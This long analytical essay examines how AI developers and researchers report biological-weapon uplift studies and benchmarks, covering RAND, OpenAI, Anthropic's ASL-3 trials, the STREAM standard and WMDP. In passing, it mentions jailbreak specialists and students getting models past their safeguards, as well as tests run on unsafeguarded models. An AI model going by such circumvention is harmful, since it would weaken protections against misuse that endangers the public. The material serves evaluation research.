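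RAND's main conclusion, that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities, is therefore stronger than its 12 scores can support. Mouton and colleagues also relied on the chat logs, where they found no information that gave the chatbot teams a meaningful advantage. They published four excerpts from the logs, but edited the prompts to hide how the teams had obtained the responses. An outsider can check the statistics but has to trust RAND about the rest of the logs.

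Three extra teams worked on the third scenario with a chatbot. Two teams with little experience of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of specialists in jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards), scored 5.24, the highest in the study. RAND attributed that result to diligent reading of academic papers, not to the chatbot. It also warned that only four experts had marked the plan and that they had skipped the group discussion, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Differences between teams apparently mattered more than access to a model, which is a serious problem for an experiment with one team in each cell of the table.

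The published scores also contain a small error. For 14 of the 15 plans, the viability score matches the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores. The exception is a plan from one of the inexperienced teams, whose two scores are printed as 3.00 and 1.25. Their geometric mean is 1.94, but the reported viability score is 1.25. One of the figures is presumably wrong. The error does not affect the main comparison, and the team comes last either way, but it could not have been found from group averages.

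RAND did not publish the plans, so outsiders cannot rescore them. Walsh observed that plans with similarly poor scores may have failed for different reasons, and that comparing their contents could help identify ways to prevent attacks. RAND could make that comparison itself or let a vetted reviewer do it.

It also withheld the names of the chatbots it tested, to keep single examples from creating misconceptions about a particular model rather than to reduce any hazard. Without the names, other researchers cannot replicate the study exactly. The result is also harder to interpret, because the study measured each model together with its safeguards, and LLM A refused many detailed questions. Readers who do not know which model it was cannot judge how easily an attacker might have removed those safeguards.

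### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared at the end of the same month. The study involved 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each participant attempted five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

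With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and described the uplift as mild at most. It found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

Readers can see some weaknesses without any secret material. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. The larger gain among biologists could therefore reflect their expertise, the unrestricted model or both. OpenAI also suspected that completeness scores rose partly because language models write long answers, whereas people searching the internet do not always write down every detail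 they find. New graders could investigate this if they had the answers and the rubric.

OpenAI withheld the tasks and rubrics as information hazards, apart from one sample task and a few sample criteria, but offered the raw data for download. It also kept the sample small, partly because every participant would learn something about biological threats and partly because of cost and time. The study could therefore detect only very large effects. Each task involved a different biological agent so that nobody could assemble the answers into a single recipe. This was sensible, but it meant that no participant tried to carry one project from beginning to end. Publishing the tasks would not make up for the small sample or the lack of a complete project.

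| Study | Reanalysis | Validity review | Rescoring | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Impossible; no scores | Partial; questions described in outline | Impossible; no detailed records | Possible in rough form with the same public chatbots |
| Gopal and colleagues | Counts for each redacted item; no control group | Needs the private checklist | Chat logs on request; needs the checklist | Possible with downloadable models and a new checklist |
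| Mouton and colleagues | Possible; scores for every team | Partial; general scoring scale public, full scenarios private | Needs the unpublished plans | Blocked by unnamed models and private scenarios |
| OpenAI | Possible with the raw data | One sample task; otherwise needs tasks and rubrics | Needs answers and rubrics | Needs tasks, rubrics and, for the biologists, the research model |

### Marcus and the significance test

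Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in 2024 that OpenAI's results were more worrying than the company had suggested. He objected to its use of the Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution against false positives that divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI had tested the effect of GPT-4 on five measures in each of five tasks, for both biologists and students, which makes 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce at least one false positive about 92% of the time. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as statistically significant, and none met that threshold.

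OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Marcus thought this was the test that mattered. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious question from the beginning, which was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He believed that OpenAI had underreported the risk by correcting for dozens of comparisons, though he assumed this was a mistake.

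This is a good objection, and part of OpenAI's discussion supports it. The company wrote that in tests for dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be far worse than raising a false alarm, and the Bonferroni correction makes missed effects more likely. But OpenAI had five outcome measures, and its paper mentions no preregistration to show that it chose total accuracy as the main one in advance. Its t-tests were also one-sided, testing only for improvement, which already made a significant gain easier to find. Marcus recommended a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would settle the matter better than further argument about the footnote.

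Marcus's supporting calculations are weaker. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, and among the biologists, the GPT-4 group did better on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, all five results would tend to favor that group.

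He also noted that four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached that score on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and suggested that the model might have made success four times as likely. But that ratio is based on only five high scorers. If they had been divided between the groups at random, four or more would have landed in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. OpenAI's appendix lists the t-test and several other significance tests, so Marcus was also mistaken in complaining that the company had not named its test.

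Without seeing the tasks, a critic could challenge OpenAI's choice of statistical test, and others can check the critic's arithmetic. But even if Marcus is right that GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points, whether that is a large gain depends on what the biologists had to do to earn the points. Marcus called it a lot, but he took OpenAI's methodology "for granted".

OpenAI explained that someone who missed an early step received no credit for later steps in the same category. An average gain of 0.88 could therefore mean that a few people completed an important early step or that many people added minor details. The raw scores might help distinguish the two, but only the rubric could show which step mattered. Gizmodo dropped the scale and reported an "8.8% increase in accuracy", although the percentage increase depends on the score people started from.

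The 8-out-of-10 threshold has the same problem. Marcus called it arbitrary, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. A reviewer with the tasks and rubrics could judge whether someone can score 8 without solving the hard part of a stage. But the reviewer could not tell from written answers whether that person would succeed in the laboratory, which a later trial tested with novices.

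## Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4

RAND and OpenAI found little or no benefit from chatbots in 2024, but Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints about which tools would help. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

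The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the internet-only average and called the ratio total uplift. It was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All participants made critical failures.

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if this ratio was 2.8 or below, and expected a model at 5 or above to create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to be cleared. Anthropic did clear Sonnet 4, although the participants had used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one.

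The published numbers allow a rough check of both verdicts. Anthropic printed a margin beside each average (13 points for the internet-only and Opus 4 groups, 11 for Sonnet 4) but did not explain what the margins measured. If they are standard deviations, which describe the spread of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4 and from 1.1 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Only the Opus 4 interval includes 2.8, so both verdicts look sound. But if the margins are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in the averages, the Sonnet 4 interval extends past 5 and the trial could not have cleared that model. A sentence in the card defining the margins would have settled which reading is correct without revealing anything about weapons.

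### From the trial to ASL-3

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was Anthropic's name for a set of stricter protections, including tighter security against theft of the model and filters that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material. The company's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also required them when the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

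The trial was only part of the evidence. Deloitte's red-teamers thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and several outside testers called it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. But the model performed poorly at other important stages, and its benchmark results were mixed. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 and leave Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the decision as a precaution. The company was still investigating whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards, and said it might remove them if it did not.

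### A threshold of 125%

In June 2025 Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, pointed out that the internet-only group scored 25%, so reaching the upper threshold of a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. That could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the card did not state the range of possible scores.

If scores cannot exceed 100%, the ratio to a 25% baseline cannot exceed 4. The trial could not then have shown "significant additional risk" by Anthropic's definition, even if every participant with Claude had written a perfect plan. A ratio of 5 is possible only if the internet-only group averages 20% or less.

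Anthropic had also expressed the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which it did not define. A gain of 80 percentage points, the obvious reading, would raise the 25% baseline to 105%, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg guessed that Anthropic had divided the gain by the model group's score. This fits, because when a group scores five times the baseline, the gain is four-fifths of its score. On that reading, though, the two versions of the threshold are equivalent, so the second does not help explain the first.

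The problem may have arisen because Anthropic took the thresholds from its analysis of real threats. According to the card, it adopted a similar standard for written plans to be conservative, since it considered them a much weaker proxy. A real attacker's chance of success may start far below 20%, so it could increase fivefold, but the same multiplier may not suit a writing test on which people with only the internet already score 25%. Anthropic also wrote that its best estimates of how test results translate into real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model, which the card does not set out.

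The lower threshold, which Anthropic used, does not have this problem, since 2.8 times 25% is 70%. But it is sensitive to the control group's average. If the internet-only participants had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have exceeded the threshold. With 8 to 10 people in the group, one unusually good or bad plan could move the average that far. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53 as a clear pass.

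### Weak evidence and a justified precaution

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight developers and found Anthropic the most open. It reported ten tests for Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less, and Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear risk thresholds for their individual tests, so nobody could check whether any threshold was impossible to reach.

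Ho and Berg found that most tests across the industry, apart from public benchmarks, were described in too little detail for a reader to know what they measured. They accepted that hazard might justify withholding a rubric, but not withholding the range of possible scores. They were reluctant to trust developers' results because finding a danger brings extra safety work, which gives developers a commercial incentive to test too little or underreport what they find. They thought tests by independent bodies might deserve more confidence, though some of those bodies had withheld the names of the models they tested.

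They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. Anthropic would have needed strong evidence to claim that Opus 4 could turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker, but it could apply the safeguards if it was merely unable to rule this out. An ambiguous trial with an unpublished rubric was enough to meet that lower standard. The company's public claims were also cautious. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported its chief scientist as saying only that the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists.

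This reasoning does not cover Sonnet 4. Anthropic left the stricter safeguards off that model because it believed its tests had ruled out the danger, and that claim does need strong evidence. If the rubric gave little credit for the kinds of help Sonnet 4 was good at, the trial would have understated the risk, and outsiders could not have noticed. The burden of proof also creates a longer-term problem for Opus 4, because if uncertainty is enough to impose restrictions, poor tests can keep them in place indefinitely.

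Skeptics had a more basic objection that a written plan does not directly test hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg thought this objection had some merit. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. The company acknowledged that this evidence is weak because the procedures were fairly basic and so few people took part.

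### Anthropic's reasons and later statements

Anthropic explained its omissions in general terms. In the card, it said that some thresholds and results from its weapons tests are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment testers. In the ASL-3 report, it said it was omitting details of its prioritized threats to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. Bostrom described this risk as an attention hazard, and it applies well to a rubric that lists the key steps in acquiring a weapon.

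It applies poorly to several other gaps. The card describes the participants as novices in one passage and names the two companies that supplied them, SepalAI and Mercor, but gives no details of their education. Two months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had put participants' expertise in its public tier. Deloitte had updated the rubric since Anthropic's previous trial, and under the new version the uplift from the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53. Anthropic could have described the changes in general terms, which would have helped readers judge how much the ratios depended on the rubric.

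Anthropic revised the card in July and September 2025, after Ho and Berg published their question, but the card's list of changes includes nothing about the trial. The September post repeats the basic design and shows the results again without giving the range of scores or explaining where the thresholds came from. It adds that the plans of participants with Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer critical failures than those of the internet-only group. This detail is useful because a gain in points could have come entirely from minor details of the plans.

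Anthropic also presented the result as an important update to RAND's finding that chatbots made no significant difference. Newer models probably account for some of the change, but RAND also left the chatbots' safeguards on, allowed more time and scored the plans differently. Anthropic's text gives only averages and the unexplained margins, so nobody can work out from it how much of the difference is due to better models.

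### Uplift trials in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic was running the virus-protocol trial by the time it tested Claude Opus 4.5, and later repeated it for Claude Mythos Preview. The April 2026 card replaces the ratio with a count of critical failures, and the threshold of 1.8 out of 18 is at least attainable. It is also clearer than the 2025 card in stating the number of people in each group and the total points available.

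A group could meet Anthropic's new threshold without anyone producing a workable protocol, because a single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure. The share of participants with no critical failures would be a better measure. For Mythos Preview, that share was zero. The best protocol had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also warned that experts would find even a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

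Anthropic had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times without human participants and with access to more tools. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists using the model, so the biologists may have added little to what it could write by itself. An outside team with the rubric and the unsafeguarded model could repeat this part of the study in days because it would not need to recruit participants. It would still need qualified graders, and the card does not identify the original graders.

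The same card describes a second trial, in which ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. Several external experts graded the plans. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if at least one plan was both credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results were distinguishable from those of earlier models. The graders found no such plan. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no group that worked without the model, so the graders had to imagine what the same biologists would have written with only the internet. Critics of the MIT hackathon pointed out the same missing comparison.

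The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported another scenario trial but did not include the virus-protocol trial. Five teams took part, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. Anthropic reports that the teams felt moderate to high uplift at most stages and that every plan had critical gaps. It names the broad stages where the model helped most and least, but gives no scores and again describes no comparison group. A parallel chemistry trial had a comparison group of three people.

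| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Graders | Threshold | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition, Opus 4 (May 2025) | 8–10 per group; qualifications not given | Internet only | Deloitte | Ratios of 2.8 and 5 | Group averages with unexplained margins |
| Virus protocol, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 28 PhD-level biologists in three groups | Internet only; older model | Not named | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | Averages; the internet-only average only in a chart |
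| Catastrophic scenario, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 10 PhD-level biologists | None described | External experts, not named | One credible, substantially uplifted plan, distinguishable from earlier models' results | Described in words |
| Catastrophic scenario, Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Five teams of three | None described | External experts, not named | None stated | Described in words |

The strongest evidence for placing Mythos 5 above Anthropic's higher threshold came from a harmless proxy task, an earlier version of the crop-defence exercise that the company later ran for Mythos 5.1. Six teams had access to the model. Three included specialists in plant disease, and three had generalist biologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, generalists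 would take the top two places by chance 20% of the time if the two kinds of team were equally good. Expert graders also estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours in the exercise, but no team attempted it without AI to test that estimate.

Readers of the June card therefore got less numerical evidence from the human weapons trials just as Anthropic's decision became harder. The company said that Mythos 5 was near its higher threshold, but it had not repeated the virus-protocol trial, so nobody outside could compare the model with Mythos Preview on the same human test. Even a reviewer with all the private files could not have learned from them whether the model's biological designs worked, because Anthropic had not been able to check this in a laboratory.

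Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, used Mythos Preview to illustrate how far outsiders are from being able to reproduce such findings. They chose this case because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure currently observable. Anthropic had published a long technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organizations had released their own evaluations, but important parts of the risk assessment were redacted and the main capability tests relied heavily on internal methods.

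## STREAM, a reporting standard, and three model reports measured against it

Several gaps in Anthropic's account of its Opus 4 trial, such as the undefined margins and the missing score range, had nothing to do with hazardous biology. Anthropic could have caught them with a checklist before publication. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers can follow it when they write a model report, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished report.

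### An earlier critique of OpenAI's tests

STREAM grew out of a checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its eight authors. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Righetti, 2024), he examined OpenAI's report on its model o1-preview. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI had concluded that the model could help experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help novices, who would also need hands-on laboratory skills. If OpenAI had found that the model could meaningfully help novices, its own policy would have required it to add safeguards before release.

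OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti reasoned that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find faults in laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 81%. The test's creators had reported that human experts using Google scored about 79%, but OpenAI left this out of its report. On a private test of tacit knowledge, a near-final version of the model scored 69.1%, and OpenAI gave neither an expert score nor a sample question. The model scored clearly below the experts only on a test about DNA cloning, with 39.4% to their 60%. Righetti doubted that this test was very informative about weapons, because its creators had designed it for professional research.

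He also noticed that four of the five results on the cloning test were exactly 39.4%, and wondered whether something had gone wrong. He gave the test's length as 41 questions, but no number of correct answers out of 41 comes to 39.4%. The only length up to 41 that can produce that score is 33 questions, with 13 answered correctly. Unless OpenAI averaged several runs, it may have used a shortened test, which would make ties more likely. OpenAI could have shown whether it did by stating the number of questions.

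Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to check, and said other companies published much less. A developer that publishes little is harder to criticize. A shared checklist reduces that advantage because omissions count against the developer.

### The 28 criteria

Staff of SecureBio, Stanford University, the policy research group GovAI and METR, which evaluates AI models, helped write STREAM. The three lead authors drafted separate versions, merged them, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. AI companies therefore had some influence over the standard that others would use to grade them. But developers also have a weaker case for calling a criterion hazardous, because reviewers have already looked for that problem.

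The 28 criteria fall into six groups. The last column applies the earlier analysis of hazardous materials to each group.

| Group | Criteria | What a report should contain | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The feared misuse; scores that would indicate or rule out danger; a sample question and answer | Detailed threat model; sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions; origin of the answer key; how graders worked and how often they agreed | Rubric or grading instructions |
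| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and limits | Ways around safeguards; elicitation recipes |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores; uncertainty; number of runs; results under other conditions | Little |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, recruitment and working conditions, or the reason for having none | Little |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; a short-term forecast; time allowed for review; disagreements | Little |

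For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for also providing a longer list of details. The minimum for uncertainty is a measure such as a confidence interval with its confidence level, which may appear only in a chart. For full credit, the report must also give the number of runs and state the uncertainty numerically. A report that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty earns no points for this criterion.

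McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion. This is too strict, because a report that omits a forecast for the next few months fails just as one that omits a score does, even though a reader can check a score without the forecast. The individual grades are more useful than the pass mark.

The standard grades the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. A grader also cannot tell whether the report is true. If a developer writes that the people scoring its test did not know which answers came from a model, the report gets credit whether or not that is accurate.

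Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues also offered preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies after interviewing people who had run them. They recommend that researchers explain how they chose the task, what they meant by "novice", how they recruited participants, what AI training they provided, and how they kept the control group from using AI after hours. Anthropic's Opus 4 card would not have met this standard because it gave no details of participants' education. Many interviewees also considered written planning tasks highly dubious stand-ins for real attacks, an objection that even a complete description of the trial would not answer.

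### What an attestation secures

Under STREAM, developers lose no points for omitting hazardous details if their report confirms that an independent party received those specific details and that party provides an attestation. Anthropic's statement that it shares its complete Opus 4 assessment with outside testers would therefore not be enough without a statement from one of those testers.

An attestation puts a second organization's reputation at stake, but its usefulness depends on what that organization says it checked. Suppose a government institute reviewed the 18 critical-failure gates in Anthropic's virus trial. If it wrote "We received the rubric", readers would learn only that the rubric exists. They would learn the result of a validity review, without learning what any gate is, if it wrote "Two virologists read all 18 gates and found that 15 would stop a real attempt". STREAM's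 general rule requires only an attestation "relevant to this information", so either statement might qualify.

The rule also sets no minimum for the reviewer's expertise, time or access to the original answers, and doesn't address who pays for the review or whether the reviewer may publish objections. Readers have to take these points on trust unless the attestation covers them. A footnote covers details that could help attackers get past safeguards, which the developer need only share with at least one outside party.

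Independence can be hard to judge as well. SecureBio, which assesses models before release and could give attestations, also created some of the tests that developers use. It has the expertise to review a virology test, but in some cases it would be vouching for its own work. STREAM could require each attestation to list what the reviewer received, what the reviewer did with it, and which questions remained open. This would make the standard stricter without exposing hazardous information.

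### Grading three reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard, so the grades describe existing reporting practice rather than compliance with it. The assessment left out red-teaming and uplift studies, including Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial.

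All three graders had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded independently and recorded their reasons. All three then discussed disagreements, occasionally settling one by majority vote. The Gemini report had only one initial grader. The graders invited each company's safety team to object before finalizing the results. They acknowledged that some subjective judgment was unavoidable, but their paper does not include their rate of agreement, which STREAM asks developers to report for human graders.

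At most 23 of the 28 criteria normally apply to any single test, because some apply only to human graders, others only to automated ones, and others depend on whether the test has a human baseline. Reed and colleagues found that at least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23, and at least one fully met eight. The counts for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

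Ho and Berg had judged Anthropic the most open developer a few months earlier, partly because it reported the most tests. But a report that lists many tests can look more transparent than it is if it gives little detail about each one. Reed and colleagues measured how fully each company described a test, and by that measure Anthropic had no clear lead over OpenAI.

All three companies used a version of SecureBio's virology test but disclosed different things about it. Google DeepMind printed labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic printed human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. OpenAI also used an easier answer format than the one SecureBio later recommended, which affected what readers could conclude from its score.

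Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how capable the model was. Reed and colleagues added expert scores that were already public and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers could not have learned from Google DeepMind's report that the model was near expert level.

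The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a broader comparison of eight developers, lists human and expert baselines among the details in the same Gemini report. But the results chart that Reed and colleagues reproduced shows no baselines. The institute may have used a different version of the report or a looser definition of a baseline. STREAM's narrower questions make such a discrepancy easier to trace because a grader must cite the number of participants, their qualifications and their scores.

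The three graded reports were among the most detailed of their time, so grades for the whole industry would probably have been lower. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned tests related to weapons but did not describe the method, and it found no mention of chemical or biological testing for DeepSeek's R1.

### The criteria that no report met

There were seven criteria that none of the reports met, even partly. Reed and colleagues discuss three of them: providing a sample question, describing elicitation in detail, and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

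Developers may have left out details about elicitation partly because publishing them could be hazardous or reveal commercial secrets. Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about whether to publish such details. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish what they safely can and use an attestation to confirm that the testers followed good practice.

A developer can say what would have changed its conclusion without revealing hazardous biology. For example, it could write that it would have assigned a higher risk level if the model had beaten experts on two benchmarks and raised novices' scores by 30 percentage points. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but did not publish them in this form. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say how it combined the results to reach a conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that some developers prefer to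 weigh the evidence as a whole, and would let developers revise their conditions as they learn more. But without any stated conditions, a developer can explain away almost any result after seeing it.

The lack of a sample question matters most when a test is private. Anthropic's Opus 4 card reports on a set of 33 questions by Deloitte about biological weapons and specific steps towards making them. Without a sample, readers cannot tell whether the questions require isolated facts or planning, whether they have precise answers, or how much technical detail a good answer needs. A high score could therefore mean that the model has memorized a textbook or that it can work through a difficult practical problem.

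One redacted example of Deloitte's questions would let readers distinguish a quiz from a planning exercise without revealing the plan. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that blacks out the pathogen's name, the intended change and the steps of the answer. Readers can still see that the question calls for a detailed protocol and assumes access to a high-containment laboratory, and that the hidden parts of the answer run to about a thousand words. The researchers also note that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

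OpenAI had published a redacted sample in its 2024 study of 100 participants, so doing so was practical, but the o3 report did not include one. Publishing one of Deloitte's 33 questions would also do little to spoil the test for later models, since the other 32 would remain private.

However, a single question can't show whether the other 32 are sound, and a developer could choose an unusually impressive one. Under STREAM, the developer should say whether the sample question is representative, but readers cannot verify the answer. An outside reviewer could pick the question at random and attest to having done so. Even if the sample is representative, a test of 33 questions gives only a rough measurement. A model that answered 17 correctly would score 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 68%.

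### Government guidance and reports from 2026

Government institutes have begun to offer similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is part of a series by members of an international network of public AI evaluation bodies. It recommends that evaluators disclose at least a test's purpose and method, the model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM asks for the affiliations of test designers and human graders but has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest. Affiliations alone may not show that the developer is a major client of a grader's employer.

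For hazardous datasets, ISED advises evaluators to explain how they created and checked the questions, and to publish descriptive data and possibly synthetic examples. A synthetic question is safer to publish than a redacted real one because it need not contain any part of the test. But it is weaker evidence, because outsiders cannot see how closely it resembles the real questions. An attestation that the synthetic and real questions are similar in type and difficulty would help.

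ISED separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer, much as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers do. But ISED does not ask trusted bodies to publish their conclusions. An evaluator could follow the guidance by showing a government institute its full rubric, and the public might never learn that the institute found the rubric inadequate. STREAM's attestation rule is better on this point, though it requires little of the attestation.

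Two proposals from January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), cite STREAM. But no developer appears to have formally adopted the standard in a 2026 model report, and no one appears to have published a grading of such a report. Some of Anthropic's later disclosures would probably earn credit, such as the results for two versions of a virology benchmark in the Mythos 5.1 card, though these few details are not enough for a full assessment.

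Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, and they called for further gradings. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, includes the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. The o3 report had at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria in its description of that test. Grading the new account by the same rules would be fairly easy and would show whether OpenAI now describes the test more fully.

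## Two biology tests, one public and one restricted

A sample question shows what kind of test a developer used, but readers need the whole set to judge whether the questions are sound. Anyone can download the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used biology benchmark, but SecureBio restricts access to another, its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

### Questions close to hazardous knowledge

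In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected to the private tests that AI developers were using. They argued that secrecy held back research on reducing misuse, and that each test covered so few routes to a weapon that a model with a low score might still help with other routes. They wanted a test that any researcher could run, but publishing truly dangerous questions and answers would also have helped attackers.

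They therefore wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Some cover precursors, the topics a person would have to understand first. For example, published research on enhancing known pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses. Others cover neighbours, which are topics near the edge of a sensitive one, or components, which are single parts of a larger capability.

Academics and consultants wrote the WMDP questions from threat models they had drawn up for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question is multiple-choice with four options, and at least two experts from different organizations checked it. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. Ho and Berg put the biology part at 1,273 questions, while one version of the WMDP paper gives 1,520. Anyone comparing two WMDP scores should therefore check that both come from the same set, even though the test is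 public.

Before release, Li and colleagues asked experts to flag sensitive questions and removed them. Two more experts then judged each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private set.

The WMDP team used the private set to find out whether the public questions could stand in for more hazardous ones. They tested two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after "unlearning", extra training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut Zephyr's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Each model scored similarly on the private questions, both before and after unlearning. The unlearning method did not use the WMDP questions, so the team had not simply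 trained the models to fail the test.

This evidence is useful but limited. The comparison covers only two models, and a score of about 65% on 122 questions has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. The private questions also came from the same project as the public ones and had the same format, so the comparison provides little evidence about practical laboratory ability. Outsiders cannot repeat it without the 122 private questions, so the case for using the public test as a substitute depends partly on a restricted test.

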